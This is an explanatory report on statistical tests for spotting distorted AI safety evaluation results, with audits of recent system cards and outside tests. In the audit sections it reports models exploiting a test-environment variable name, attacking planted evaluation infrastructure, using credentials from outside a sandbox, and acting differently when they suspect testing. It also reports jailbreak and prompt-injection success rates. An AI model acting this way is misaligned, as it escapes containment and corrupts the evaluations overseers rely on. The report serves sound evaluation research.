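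For agents, Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If a run costs $10 and succeeds 5% of the time, a success costs $200 on average. AISI and Irregular found that as the budget per run grows, this cost first falls because more runs succeed, then rises as money goes into runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker would prefer the budget that minimizes this cost, so a test with a much smaller budget overstates the cost of an attack.

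The right measure also depends on whether an attacker needs one success or many. An attacker needs to extract instructions for a weapon only once, since people can copy them, so the relevant figure is the chance of at least one success in as many attempts as a serious attacker could make. A fraudster who needs a new harmful answer for every victim pays for each one, so the relevant figure is the cost per success. Doubling that cost could make the fraud unprofitable even though repeated attempts still eventually succeed.

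## Statistical tests for distortion in reported results

Readers of a safety report usually see the final score but not the attempts, reruns and exclusions behind it. Outsiders can sometimes detect these choices with statistical tests, and can detect more with many published results, logs of every trial, or access to the model. Researchers developed most of these tests for psychology, medicine and economics. Few published studies apply them to AI safety results, so the evidence on how well they work comes almost entirely from other fields.

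### Checking a single percentage

A count of harmful answers is a whole number, so only some percentages are possible. With 50 trials, each harmful answer adds 2 percentage points, so a rate of 3.7% can't occur. GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means) is a general test for such impossible values. It takes the range of values that would round to the reported figure, multiplies both ends by the number of trials, and checks whether a whole number lies between them. For 3.7% of 50 trials, the range runs from 1.825 to 1.875, which contains no whole number. The R package scrutiny automates the test for percentages and averages.

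An impossible percentage can also suggest how it arose. With 60 or fewer trials, a failure rate rounds to 3.7% only if there was one failure in 27 trials or two in 54. If the developer planned 50 trials, it may have dropped 23 or added four, or it may have made a typing error.

The check depends on knowing how the developer calculated the score. Fifty prompts run six times each could give 3.7%, because 11 out of 300 rounds to 3.7%, but fifty prompts run ten times each could not. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute in psychology over how many ratings went into each score. A critic assumed one rating per participant and found impossible averages in a set of experiments. The original researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of the averages possible.

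GRIM also catches fewer errors as the number of trials grows. For percentages reported to one decimal place, it would catch about 95% of random wrong figures from 50 trials and 39% from 610. From 1,000 trials on, every such percentage is possible, so GRIM can't catch any.

Several scores from one test can reveal more than a single score. Suppose a refusal test includes harmful and harmless prompts, and the developer reports the share handled correctly in each group and overall. The overall share must lie between the other two, and all three must come from the same whole-number counts. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, search for counts that fit every reported score. In an example from their software, *mlscorecheck* (2023), a classifier gets 81 of 100 positive cases and 850 of 1,000 negative cases right,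 for an accuracy of 84.64%. If the reported accuracy were 84.74%, no counts would fit.

Fazekas and Kovács used this method to find out which protocol medical researchers had followed. Many papers tested software that traces blood vessels in the same 20 retinal images. Some measured accuracy only within the circular area showing the retina, while others included the dark border, which is easy to classify and raises accuracy. About 30% of the scores from 100 papers fitted neither protocol, and the rest fitted exactly one. Researchers had therefore been ranking methods by scores that weren't comparable.

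Fazekas and Kovács call the inconsistencies they find certain because their method cannot raise a false alarm. An inconsistency proves only that either the scores or the assumed set-up is wrong. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) makes the same point and adds a "not assessable" category for reports that give too little information to check.

An outsider can also recompute the confidence interval. Suppose a developer runs 50 prompts ten times each and reports a harm rate of 4%, plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. The textbook formula gives that margin for 500 independent trials, so the developer probably treated the repeats as independent. With 50 independent trials, the margin would be 5.4 points. Very small differences may come from the choice of formula. For 299 harmless answers out of 300, the textbook margin is 0.65 points, but Anthropic reported 0.66, the margin given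 by Student's t distribution.

### Looking for patterns in many results

If developers rerun or extend tests until they pass, results may bunch just on the passing side of the threshold. A *caliper test* compares the number of results just above the threshold with the number just below it. Suppose 20 published harm rates lie close to a 1% limit and 16 of them are below it. If each rate were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of 16 or more being below the limit would be about 0.6%.

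Honest results can also bunch just below a limit. Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2024), in *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking*, leave caliper tests out of their comparison because true effects alone can produce a hump. This is a serious problem for AI safety results, because a developer may keep training a model until it meets the limit and then stop. The true harm rates would then cluster just below the limit even if every test were run and reported honestly. Tests with few trials also distort the pattern. With 101 trials, one failure gives 0.99% and two give 1.98%, so the only possible result near a 1% limit is a pass.

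#### P-curves and their assumptions

A *p-curve* is the distribution of p-values across many studies. If there are no real effects, all p-values are equally likely and the curve is flat. Real effects make small p-values more common, so the curve falls from left to right. Trying different analyses until the p-value drops below 5% is a form of *p-hacking*, and it can create a jump in the curve at 5%.

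Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2021), in *Detecting p-hacking*, prove that for many common tests, the curve of p-values without p-hacking never rises as p increases, whatever the mix of true effects. For t-tests, which divide an estimate by its standard error, they also prove upper limits on the curve's height. These results require test statistics that vary continuously, and the tested hypothesis must usually specify a single value, such as an effect of zero.

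Small pass-or-fail safety tests violate both conditions. Suppose a system passes if the test rejects the hypothesis that its harm rate is at least 1%. A test of 299 trials gives a p-value of 4.95% with no failures and 19.9% with one, and no value in between is possible. If many developers plan the minimum of 299 trials, all their results with no failures will have p-values just under 5%, which looks like p-hacking. The hypothesis also covers every rate above 1%, so systems with much higher rates will produce many p-values near 100% even when results are reported honestly, and the curve can rise.

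A developer's AI evaluation report may contain only a few dozen results that share a model, a grader and perhaps some prompts. If the grader is too lenient, all the results shift together, so they can't be treated as independent studies. Statisticians also disagree about whether p-curves can show that a set of findings contains real evidence. Replication Index's *How Bad is P-Curve Really and Why Should We Care?* discusses a 2025 critique by Richard Morey and Clintin Davis-Stober and a reply by Uri Simonsohn.

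#### When selection leaves no trace

Some selective reporting cannot be detected from published results, however many there are. In *When is p-hacking detectable?*, Faridani (2026) proves this for t-statistics, the numbers that t-tests produce. Without p-hacking, a t-statistic is the true effect, measured in standard errors, plus random noise from a standard normal distribution.

Suppose the true effects also follow a standard bell curve, with an average of zero, and every researcher runs two tests and reports the larger result. Each published number is then

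true effect + the larger of two noise terms.

Suppose the true effects in one field follow a standard bell curve, measured in standard errors, and each study runs twice and publishes the larger result. Each published number is then a true effect plus the larger of two noise terms. An honest field would produce the same distribution if its noise followed the bell curve and its true effects were distributed like the larger of two noise terms, so a test can't distinguish the two fields from their published numbers alone. If the noise terms are independent, the average effect in the first field appears to be 0.56 standard errors when it is really zero. A developer that runs every evaluation twice and publishes the better result could likewise leave no evidence of the selection in its published results.

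Selective reporting can be hidden this way only if the true effects are spread out smoothly enough. If every true effect is zero, picking the largest of eight results makes the published results vary less than honestly reported results could. Threshold-chasing, in which researchers try again only if the first result isn't significant, always leaves a jump in the distribution of results at the significance threshold. Elliott and colleagues also found that threshold-chasing is easier to detect than picking the smallest p-value.

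Understated standard errors can also be undetectable. In Faridani's example, researchers study effects that are all zero but report standard errors half the correct size. They get significant results 33% of the time instead of 5%, and their results look exactly like those of honest studies of real effects that vary in size. Evaluators could make this mistake by treating repeats as independent when comparing equally safe models.

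Even detectable selection takes a lot of data to find. When true effects cover a range of values, a small amount of selection looks almost the same as a small change in those effects. Faridani shows that if the share of selective reporters is on the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of results, no valid test detects them more often than it raises false alarms. This is a large-sample result, but as a rough guide, 1/√n is 10% for 100 results.

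Faridani also introduces a test that measures how far the published distribution is from the nearest one that honest reporting could produce. Given enough data, the test finds every detectable kind of selection. It found distortion among 19,155 t-statistics from economics articles, in all four research designs studied, but none among 17,680 from medical trials. Few collections of safety results are nearly that large, so finding no distortion in them would be weak evidence of honest reporting.

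### Twelve clean tests

Another approach, the test for excess significance, adds up each study's power to get the expected number of positive results, then checks whether the observed number is too high. Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2007) introduced the test and found a clear or possible excess in six of eight large medical meta-analyses, but described the test as exploratory. Francis (2013), in *Replication, statistical consistency, and publication bias*, explains that experiments on a real effect should sometimes fail by chance, so an unbroken run of successes can be "too good to be true".

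Suppose twelve published safety tests each report no harmful answers in 50 trials. An outsider then runs 500 new trials of each test and finds ten harmful answers every time, a harm rate of 2%. At that rate, a 50-trial test is clean 36% of the time, so about 4.4 of the twelve should have been clean. If the trials are independent, the chance that all twelve would be clean is

0.98⁶⁰⁰ = 0.0000054,

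or about five in a million. This calculation treats 2% as exact. Comparing the original 0 failures in 600 trials directly with the 120 in 6,000, which allows for chance in the retest too, gives about one in 100,000.

Selective reporting could easily explain the pattern. A developer that ran 33 such tests would get 12 clean ones on average, and could publish only those without falsifying a single trial. But the original tests may also have differed from the retest:

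| What was different about the original tests | Chance that all twelve are clean |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0005% |
| The grader missed half of the harmful answers | 0.2% |
| The grader missed three quarters of them | 5% |
| Safeguards blocked 95% of them | 55% |
| All twelve used the same 50 prompts, each of which always or never causes harm | 36% |

The last row assumes that the retest used new prompts. The model may also have changed, because providers sometimes update a model without renaming it. The retest itself could be wrong. If its grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, the retest will show a 2% harm rate for a system that never does harm. Or the outsider may have chosen which results to include. A critic who picks the twelve clean tests from 33 published ones creates the same pattern, even though the developer hid nothing.

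The outsider can tell many of these explanations apart with the original transcripts and an archived copy of the model. If the retest's grader finds harmful answers in the original transcripts, the difference in grading explains at least part of the gap. If it finds none, the outsider can run the original prompts on the archived model with the original settings.

#### The dispute over expected successes

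The statistician Richard Morey argues in *Statistical alchemy and the "test for excess significance"* (BayesFactor, 2015) that the expected number of successes depends on an unknown stopping rule. Suppose a developer runs tests one at a time, stops at the first failure and publishes everything. Any set of twelve tests produced this way contains eleven passes, although the formula predicts 4.4. A large excess of passes can therefore appear even when no results are hidden.

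Greg Francis replied in the comments that a laboratory following such a rule would run a varying number of experiments, and that the formula is right on average over all of them. Morey answered that the test looks at sets of a given size, and that the average for those sets can differ. Morey is right, but his point matters less for a perfect record. Whatever rule a developer uses to stop adding tests, the first twelve will all be clean only about five times in a million if the harm rate is 2% and the trials are independent.

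The expected number is harder to estimate without a retest. Analysts often use the average effect in the published studies, which may itself be distorted. Replication Index's *Power Failure* (2026) describes this as reasonable when the studies have similar true effects, but problematic when the effects differ. If the analyst underestimates average power, the test can wrongly suggest bias.

### Replaying a test from its logs

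Logs of every trial let an outsider test the effect of the stopping rule directly. Suppose a system passes if its observed harm rate is below 1%, and the developer reports one failure in 101 trials, which is a pass. The log shows that the software ran 400 trials, with failures at trials 31, 164, 205, 262, 318 and 377. The harm rate over all 400 trials is 1.5%, so the system fails.

The outsider can first calculate the verdict at every possible stopping point. From trial 50 to trial 400, the system passes at 67 of 351 points and never after trial 204, so the published pass depends on stopping early.

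Shuffling the trials shows how much a flexible stopping rule could have helped. If a tester checks after every trial from the 50th on, 68% of the possible orderings of these 400 results produce a pass at some point. Shuffling can also test whether the actual order was unusually lucky. The first 101 trials contain no more than one failure in 53% of orderings, so this log alone is not suspicious. The chance that twelve independent logs like this one would all show the same pattern is about one in 2,000.

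Shuffling assumes that the order of the trials doesn't matter. If the developer ran easy prompts first, or changed the model partway through, the outsider should shuffle only within groups of comparable trials. Replay also can't show what would have happened after the log ends, so if the developer had stopped the software at trial 101, the outsider would need new trials. Gaps in the trial numbers or timestamps may reveal deleted runs, unless the developer renumbered the log.

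#### Trying every reasonable protocol

A *multiverse analysis* recalculates the result under every reasonable combination of choices. Suppose the harmful answer at trial 31 gave only partial help, so testers could reasonably count it as harmful or harmless. The run at trial 164 crashed after the harmful answer, so they could keep it or exclude it. With four stopping points, there are 16 protocols:

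| Trials run before stopping | Count partial help, keep crashed run | Ignore partial help, keep crashed run | Count partial help, exclude crashed run | Ignore partial help, exclude crashed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 200 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 300 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 400 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The system passes under 8 of the 16 protocols. It passes under every protocol that stops after 101 trials and under none that stops after 400, so the stopping point matters more here than the grading or the exclusions. The 400-trial results deserve more weight because they use the most data. Passing under half the protocols doesn't mean the system has a 50% chance of being safe, because the protocols use overlapping data and the share that pass depends on which ones the analyst includes.

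An analyst can manipulate a multiverse analysis by adding many near-identical protocols that favour one verdict. Analysts shouldn't mix protocols that measure different things, such as the harm rate for one attempt and the chance of harm in 50 attempts.

### Correcting the best of many scores

Luck can explain why one of 50 attack templates scores best, or why one of several candidates looks safest. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. If a developer tests ten system prompts in 200 independent trials each, and every prompt has a true harm rate of 2%, the lowest observed rate will average about 0.65%.

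*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies the winner's curse in automated prompt search. Its method, SIREN, starts after the search has ended and the shortlist of prompts is fixed. SIREN repeatedly splits test questions that the search didn't use into two parts. It uses one part to set the weight of each prompt and the other to measure performance with those weights. It then averages the results over the splits and calculates a confidence interval that accounts for the selection.

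The experiments used 11 models and two search methods on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark. Reporting the best prompt's score on the same questions used to choose it gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

These figures exaggerate the winner's curse. The reference value uses SIREN's weights, which give a prompt that scores 10 points higher only about 10% more weight. The reference is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, and part of the gap is the real advantage of using a better prompt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap includes differences between reporting rules. They also tested a method that repeatedly splits the questions in half, picks a single winner on one half and scores it on the other. Reporting the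 winner's score on the questions used to choose it gave results only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this method, and that difference is probably a better estimate of the distortion.

#### Leaderboards

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, correct the top scores on public leaderboards. Their method draws a smaller random sample of the benchmark's tasks, with replacement, and ranks all the models again. It then measures how much higher the new winner scores on that sample than on the full benchmark. The correction for first place is this difference, averaged over thousands of samples and scaled down to match the full number of tasks.

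On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the two leading models tied at 79.2%, which the correction lowered to 78.3%. Corrections to the first-place score on 14 benchmarks ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Xu and colleagues also split each benchmark's tasks, using one half to choose the winner and the other to check its score. In this test, the correction reduced the average error in the first-place score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

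None of these benchmarks measures refusals or dangerous capabilities, but a safety leaderboard would have the same problem, because the model with the lowest observed harm rate is likely to have been lucky. The correction would work poorly for a model with no observed failures, because every resample of its results would also have none. The method also assumes that tasks are independent and, more importantly, corrects only for selection among the models on the leaderboard. If a developer privately tests 20 versions and submits only the best, the method can't correct for that selection, because the other 19 are not on the leaderboard.

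The right correction also depends on the decision being made. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates the bias in the result for the chosen option from the average bias of a procedure that repeatedly picks winners. A regulator needs to know the first to decide whether to approve one model, and the second to review how a developer selects its results.

### Retesting the model

Outsiders with access to the model can check a result without knowing how many versions or runs the developer tried. In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, Komiyama and Maehara (2018) consider a researcher who tests a new algorithm on many datasets and publishes only the best results. They show that the researcher can easily claim an improvement that doesn't exist, even when publishing almost half of the results. Correcting the p-value would require knowing how many datasets the researcher tried, and the corrected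 test would miss many real improvements.

They propose an inspector who tests the algorithm on fresh datasets and compares the two averages. If the results have a standard deviation of 1, the test statistic is

Z = (published average − fresh average) / √(1/N₁ + 1/N₂),

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of published and fresh datasets. Suppose there is no real improvement and the researcher publishes the best 33 of 66 results. The published average will be about 0.8 too high, so with 33 fresh datasets Z will be about 3.2, which is strong evidence of selection.

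An outsider who repeats a safety test should preregister the retest, fixing the prompts, grader, number of trials and analysis in advance. Otherwise the retest could be distorted in the same ways as the original. The outsider should also match the original protocol, including the system prompt and attempt budget, before changing anything.

The size of the original test limits what a retest can prove. If a developer reports one test of 50 trials with no harmful results, and a very large retest finds a harm rate of 2%, a single honestly reported test would still have had a 36% chance of showing no harm. That chance falls below 5% only if the harm rate is above 5.8%. A developer that runs several small tests and publishes only the best is therefore hard to catch.

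## Audits of published safety evaluations

A published result can mislead even if nobody has hidden anything, because it may rest on too few trials to support its conclusion. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi look for this problem in claims that a model can't do something dangerous.

### Claims that a capability is absent

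Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a one-sided test to assess the claim that a capability is rarer than a safety threshold, p₀. The null hypothesis is that the model succeeds at a rate of at least p₀, and evaluators can reject it only if the number of successes in n independent trials is low enough. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this test to published data and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

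Power here is the chance that a test will show a capability is rarer than the threshold when it really is. If the threshold is 5%, a test with 30 trials has no power, because a model with a 5% success rate would fail all 30 attempts 21% of the time, so even zero successes can't rule out a rate that high. With 59 trials, zero successes is enough to rule it out, but a model with a true rate of 1% would fail all 59 only 55% of the time. Running 124 trials and allowing up to two successes raises the power for that model to 87%.

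An underpowered test is not evidence that the model has the capability. Whether a test is underpowered also depends on which number is used to represent a policy claim, and people can reasonably disagree about that number. For example, a hundred failed attempts with no successes support a claim that the success rate is below 3%, but not a claim that it is below 1%.

The paper also derives a Wald-style sequential test and corrections for testing m capabilities at once. The sequential test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by m. For ten capabilities and a 5% threshold, it raises the minimum number of clean trials per capability from 59 to 104.

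Whether a developer needs that correction depends on what it wants to claim. Suppose a model's success rate is exactly at the 5% threshold on all ten capabilities, and the developer announces that the model lacks each capability whose test passes. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% error rate, the developer has a 40% chance of making at least one false announcement. If it releases the model only when all ten tests pass, it needs no correction, because the test for any capability at the threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing.

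### OpenAI's biology thresholds

OpenAI takes many of its thresholds from the scores of human experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, includes four tests of whether the model could help a novice create a known biological threat. A score below the threshold counts as a pass:

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Score as graded | Score with refusals counted as correct |
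|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% (36 experts) | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% (19 experts) | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% (experts' most common answers) | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% (12 experts) | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra refused many of the questions, and marking refusals as wrong makes a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI therefore also reports an upper bound that counts refusals as correct, which reverses the result of the tacit-knowledge test. The two scores are equivalent to 38 and 54 correct answers out of 60, so Astra refused 16 questions and would have needed to get ten of them right to reach the 80% threshold. It got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%, so it would probably have reached the threshold if it had answered everything, unless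 the refused questions were much harder. In its tests for the more serious Critical level, OpenAI largely avoids this problem by also running a "helpful-only" version of the model.

If the 60 questions are a sample from a larger set, the 95% Wilson interval for the upper score is 79.9% to 95.3%, which just includes the 80% threshold. On published protocols, the one test that Astra passed under both ways of counting, the interval for the upper score is 36% to 55%, which includes the 54% threshold. The thresholds are also estimates. Three of them represent roughly the 80th percentile of experts, and there is a 7% chance that all 12 experts sampled score below the true 80th percentile.

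These uncertainties probably didn't affect OpenAI's decision. Astra scored far above the virology threshold under either count. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as having High biological capability and released it with the matching safeguards. The uncertainties would matter more if a developer used the same four tests to argue that a model was below that level.

OpenAI doesn't state the number of repeats in its descriptions of the four tests, but it can be partly inferred from the decimals in the scores. A single run of the 322 virology questions can't produce 55.78%, because 179 correct answers give 55.59% and 180 give 55.90%. If each answer is either right or wrong and every question has the same number of runs, the smallest number of runs that fits the scores is five for both virology scores, three for published protocols and one for tacit knowledge. No number below seven fits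 the scores for unpublished protocols, so OpenAI may have given partial credit there or left out some runs. The 156 questions about unpublished protocols are also not all independent, because experts wrote three for each of 52 protocols.

OpenAI reports four other tests for the Critical level, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. In one, Astra ranked 1,100 variants of a viral shell by how well they package genetic material. Its rank correlation with the laboratory results was 0.528, and the threshold was 0.600. If the variants are independent, the 95% interval is roughly 0.48 to 0.57, so the sample is large enough to place this score below the threshold. The threshold is less certain, because OpenAI based it on expert guidance and calls it preliminary. OpenAI used a survey of 14 outside experts to help set the other three thresholds.

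OpenAI also explains why it is retiring a dangerous-capability test on which Astra scored 0.0%, compared with 7.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The task was to find the one protein in each group of five that binds to a target, without being told that there was only one. Some interim versions of Astra had inferred the number from a variable name in the test environment that contained the phrase "single_true". Choosing one protein at random would be right 20% of the time, so the zero may reflect how the model approached the task, or how OpenAI scored it, more than its knowledge of proteins.

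### Zero failures and repeated attacks

OpenAI also reports several results of zero violations in tests of whether Astra respects limits on its behaviour. One test uses the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which the model proves a break-in by retrieving a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI planted extra flags in the surrounding test infrastructure, which the model was not supposed to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the infrastructure 55.4% of the time and Astra never did.

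The description of the test doesn't give the number of runs, but OpenAI reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other AI agents in 0.2% of cases on the same test, which implies at least about 400 runs. If both results come from the same runs, and those runs are independent, the 95% upper limit on Astra's attack rate is at most about 0.75%. That limit applies only to these problems and two planted services. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its warnings that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

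OpenAI measures Astra's resistance to attacks in several ways. It reports the share of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that Astra refused, with 95% intervals. For attackers that adapt over several turns, it counts a success for Astra only if all n attempts fail. For its internal tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads), it reports a per-query average, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

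Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, also measured prompt injection, using 1,810 attacks. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also plots the rates for one and ten attempts, which is useful because 8.5% over 15 attempts is compatible with any one-attempt rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%. The 8.5% and the internal test's 0.21% failure rate can both be correct, since the two tests used different attacks and counted different things.

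### Anthropic's comparisons and judgements

Anthropic's malicious-programming test, which ran each of 61 prompts ten times, is one of the more fully described protocols in recent system cards. The company judged the results by comparing them with an earlier model's instead of using a fixed threshold. Its November models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, went through a larger comparative test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine them, and ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which were impossible to solve without escaping.

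Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. With 1,800 independent scenarios, the 95% interval is 2.4% to 4.0%. This sample is more than large enough to show an improvement over Mythos 5.1 (21%) and Mythos 5 (39%), but too small to distinguish Mythos 5.2 from Claude Opus 5.5 (3.3%). Detecting a true difference of 0.2 percentage points with 80% power would take about 120,000 scenarios per model, if the two models' results were independent.

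This result is also in doubt because both new models were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the 3.1% would differ from the rate in real use, and running more scenarios wouldn't fix that.

#### How high is too high

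Anthropic also has a threshold, called CB-2, for models that could replace the highly specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon. Much of the evidence comes from experts who work with the model on a difficult problem. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's results from two such exercises with 16 participants each. Thirteen participants in one exercise and 14 in the other said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model.

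Those shares are 81% (95% interval 54% to 96%) and 88% (62% to 98%). The intervals assume that participants answered independently, but they worked in teams, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The participants were also estimating what they could have done without the model, which is weaker evidence than results from a control group that worked without it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not reach the threshold, partly because no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agrees with the conclusion but asks what number would have changed it.

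*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on the previous model, points out that Anthropic depends on these labour-intensive exercises. The newest automated test for the threshold that its reviewers knew of dated from May 2026, several months before that model's release. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic more broadly for usually not explaining why their results indicate safety, especially for biology and cyberattacks. OpenAI's table of expert scores partly answers this criticism because it shows which results would have counted as a fail. The criticism applies more strongly to a threshold without a numerical cutoff.

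An estimate can be too uncertain to show whether a threshold has been reached. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of its research progress, and the company judged that Mythos 5.2 did not reach it. thezvi objects, citing an estimated speed-up of 1.88 with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 refits, the estimate was 2 or higher. Under Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's approach, the estimate can't support a claim that the speed-up is below 2. It doesn't show that the speed-up is above 2 either, so the verdict depends on which side has the burden of proof.

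The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Its policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration, and the company changed its verdict because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had also raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, so incidents outside the planned scores affected the overall judgement.

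### Reports from outside testers

The UK AI Security Institute built Zero Energy as its hardest cyber test. It simulates a company network with strong defences and no planted route in. To succeed, a model must recover the hashed (scrambled) password of an administrator in the company's research network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short.

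With 12 successes in 12 independent runs, the 95% lower limit on the success rate is 78%. With 11 out of 11 it is 76%, or 66% if the interrupted run counts as a failure. Leaving that run out makes little difference to the conclusion, and readers can check this because AISI disclosed the run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but press accounts omit its number of runs, which is needed to calculate an upper limit on its success rate.

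AISI also disclosed the resources used in each successful run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. For GPT-6 Astra, the medians were 42.6 hours and $429. Both models succeeded in every run, so the success rates alone would not show that the newer model was faster and cheaper.

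A misconfigured router changed what the test measured by letting the models reach protected internal services from the start, which AISI had not intended. The models still had no login credentials. AISI had also switched off their safeguards, and the network had no human defenders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and larger budgets or better supporting software could improve them on the network as AISI ran it. But the router error may have made success easier than it would be for an attacker who starts outside the intended network, so the 78% isn't a floor for that attacker. More runs of the same set-up wouldn't fix this. AISI plans to test one starting position inside the network and another outside it.

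METR examined Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to findings quoted by thezvi, METR considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research at Anthropic. The supporting evidence includes Anthropic's report that the model solved "a clear majority" of an internal research benchmark, which doesn't give the number of tasks or runs. thezvi suspects that METR could run only a few tests. METR also had an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one, so it is somewhat safer to apply reassuring findings to the released model, but alarming ones might not apply.

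These results entered decisions in very different ways:

| Test | What counted as a fail | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | Scoring above the expert threshold | Supported the High classification and its safeguards |
| Anthropic's sandbox test | No fixed limit reported | Contributed evidence on unsafe behaviour, which Anthropic rated a low risk |
| Anthropic's expert exercises | No number reported | Supported the finding that CB-2 was not reached |
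| Anthropic's research speed-up | A factor of two | Not reached at release, then reached because of expected progress |
| AISI's Zero Energy | Recovering the administrator's password hash | Led Britain's cyber agency to urge new risk assessments |

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. OpenAI released the model in mid-November. It already classed both Astra models at its Critical level for cybersecurity, so another failed cyber test could do little to change the classification.

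### Comparing ten models

Differences between these protocols make it hard to compare developers. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) tries to compare ten models on a common scale using public evidence. Four of the models are proprietary, and anyone can download the weights of the other six. The paper scores each model on seven indicators, including capability, resistance to one attack attempt, resistance to 100 attempts, and transparency. Higher scores are better.

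Capability scores ranged only from 0.86 to 0.92, while scores for resisting 100 attempts ranged from 0.15 to 0.52. The order of the models also changed with the number of attempts:

| Model | Score for one attempt | Score for 100 attempts | Source of the 100-attempt score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 0.95 | 0.40 | Estimated |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.95 | 0.37 | Published |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.86 | 0.48 | Estimated |
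| Llama 4 | 0.84 | 0.52 | Estimated |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.72 (estimated) | 0.15 | Published |

Llama 4 looks less safe than GPT-5.3 after one attempt and safer after 100. Such a reversal is possible, but these figures can't establish one because both 100-attempt scores are indirect estimates. Ulurmak and Kurban could transcribe a published 100-attempt result directly for only two of the ten models, compared with seven for one attempt. They warn against extrapolating the missing results. For example, if Claude Opus 4.5's scores are read as rates, its one-attempt score means a 5% chance of success. If that chance held for every attempt, 100 independent attempts would break 99.4% of requests, far more than the 63% its 100-attempt score implies.

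The paper is also unclear about how much of its data is estimated. Its table of scores marks 13 of the 70 values as estimates, including one for 100 attempts, while its table of sources marks 27, including eight for 100 attempts. Ulurmak and Kurban describe the two sets of labels as distinct, but their explanation is about scores that combine several inputs, which the 100-attempt results don't appear to do. A reader who relied on the first table would think that published 100-attempt results existed for nine models.

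Ulurmak and Kurban present the exercise as an illustration, not a ranking. The models were not a random sample, and the published scores came from different attacks, judges and model versions, so better statistics can't make them comparable afterwards. The exercise does show how little information was available for these ten models, and the shortage extends beyond them. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review by Bean and colleagues, which found that only 16% of 445 articles on benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

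### What benchmark developers know about their use

Published benchmarks may also matter less to safety decisions than their prominence suggests. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks, four in industry and one in academia. They recruited the participants through professional contacts and social media, and held the hour-long interviews between November 2025 and January 2026.

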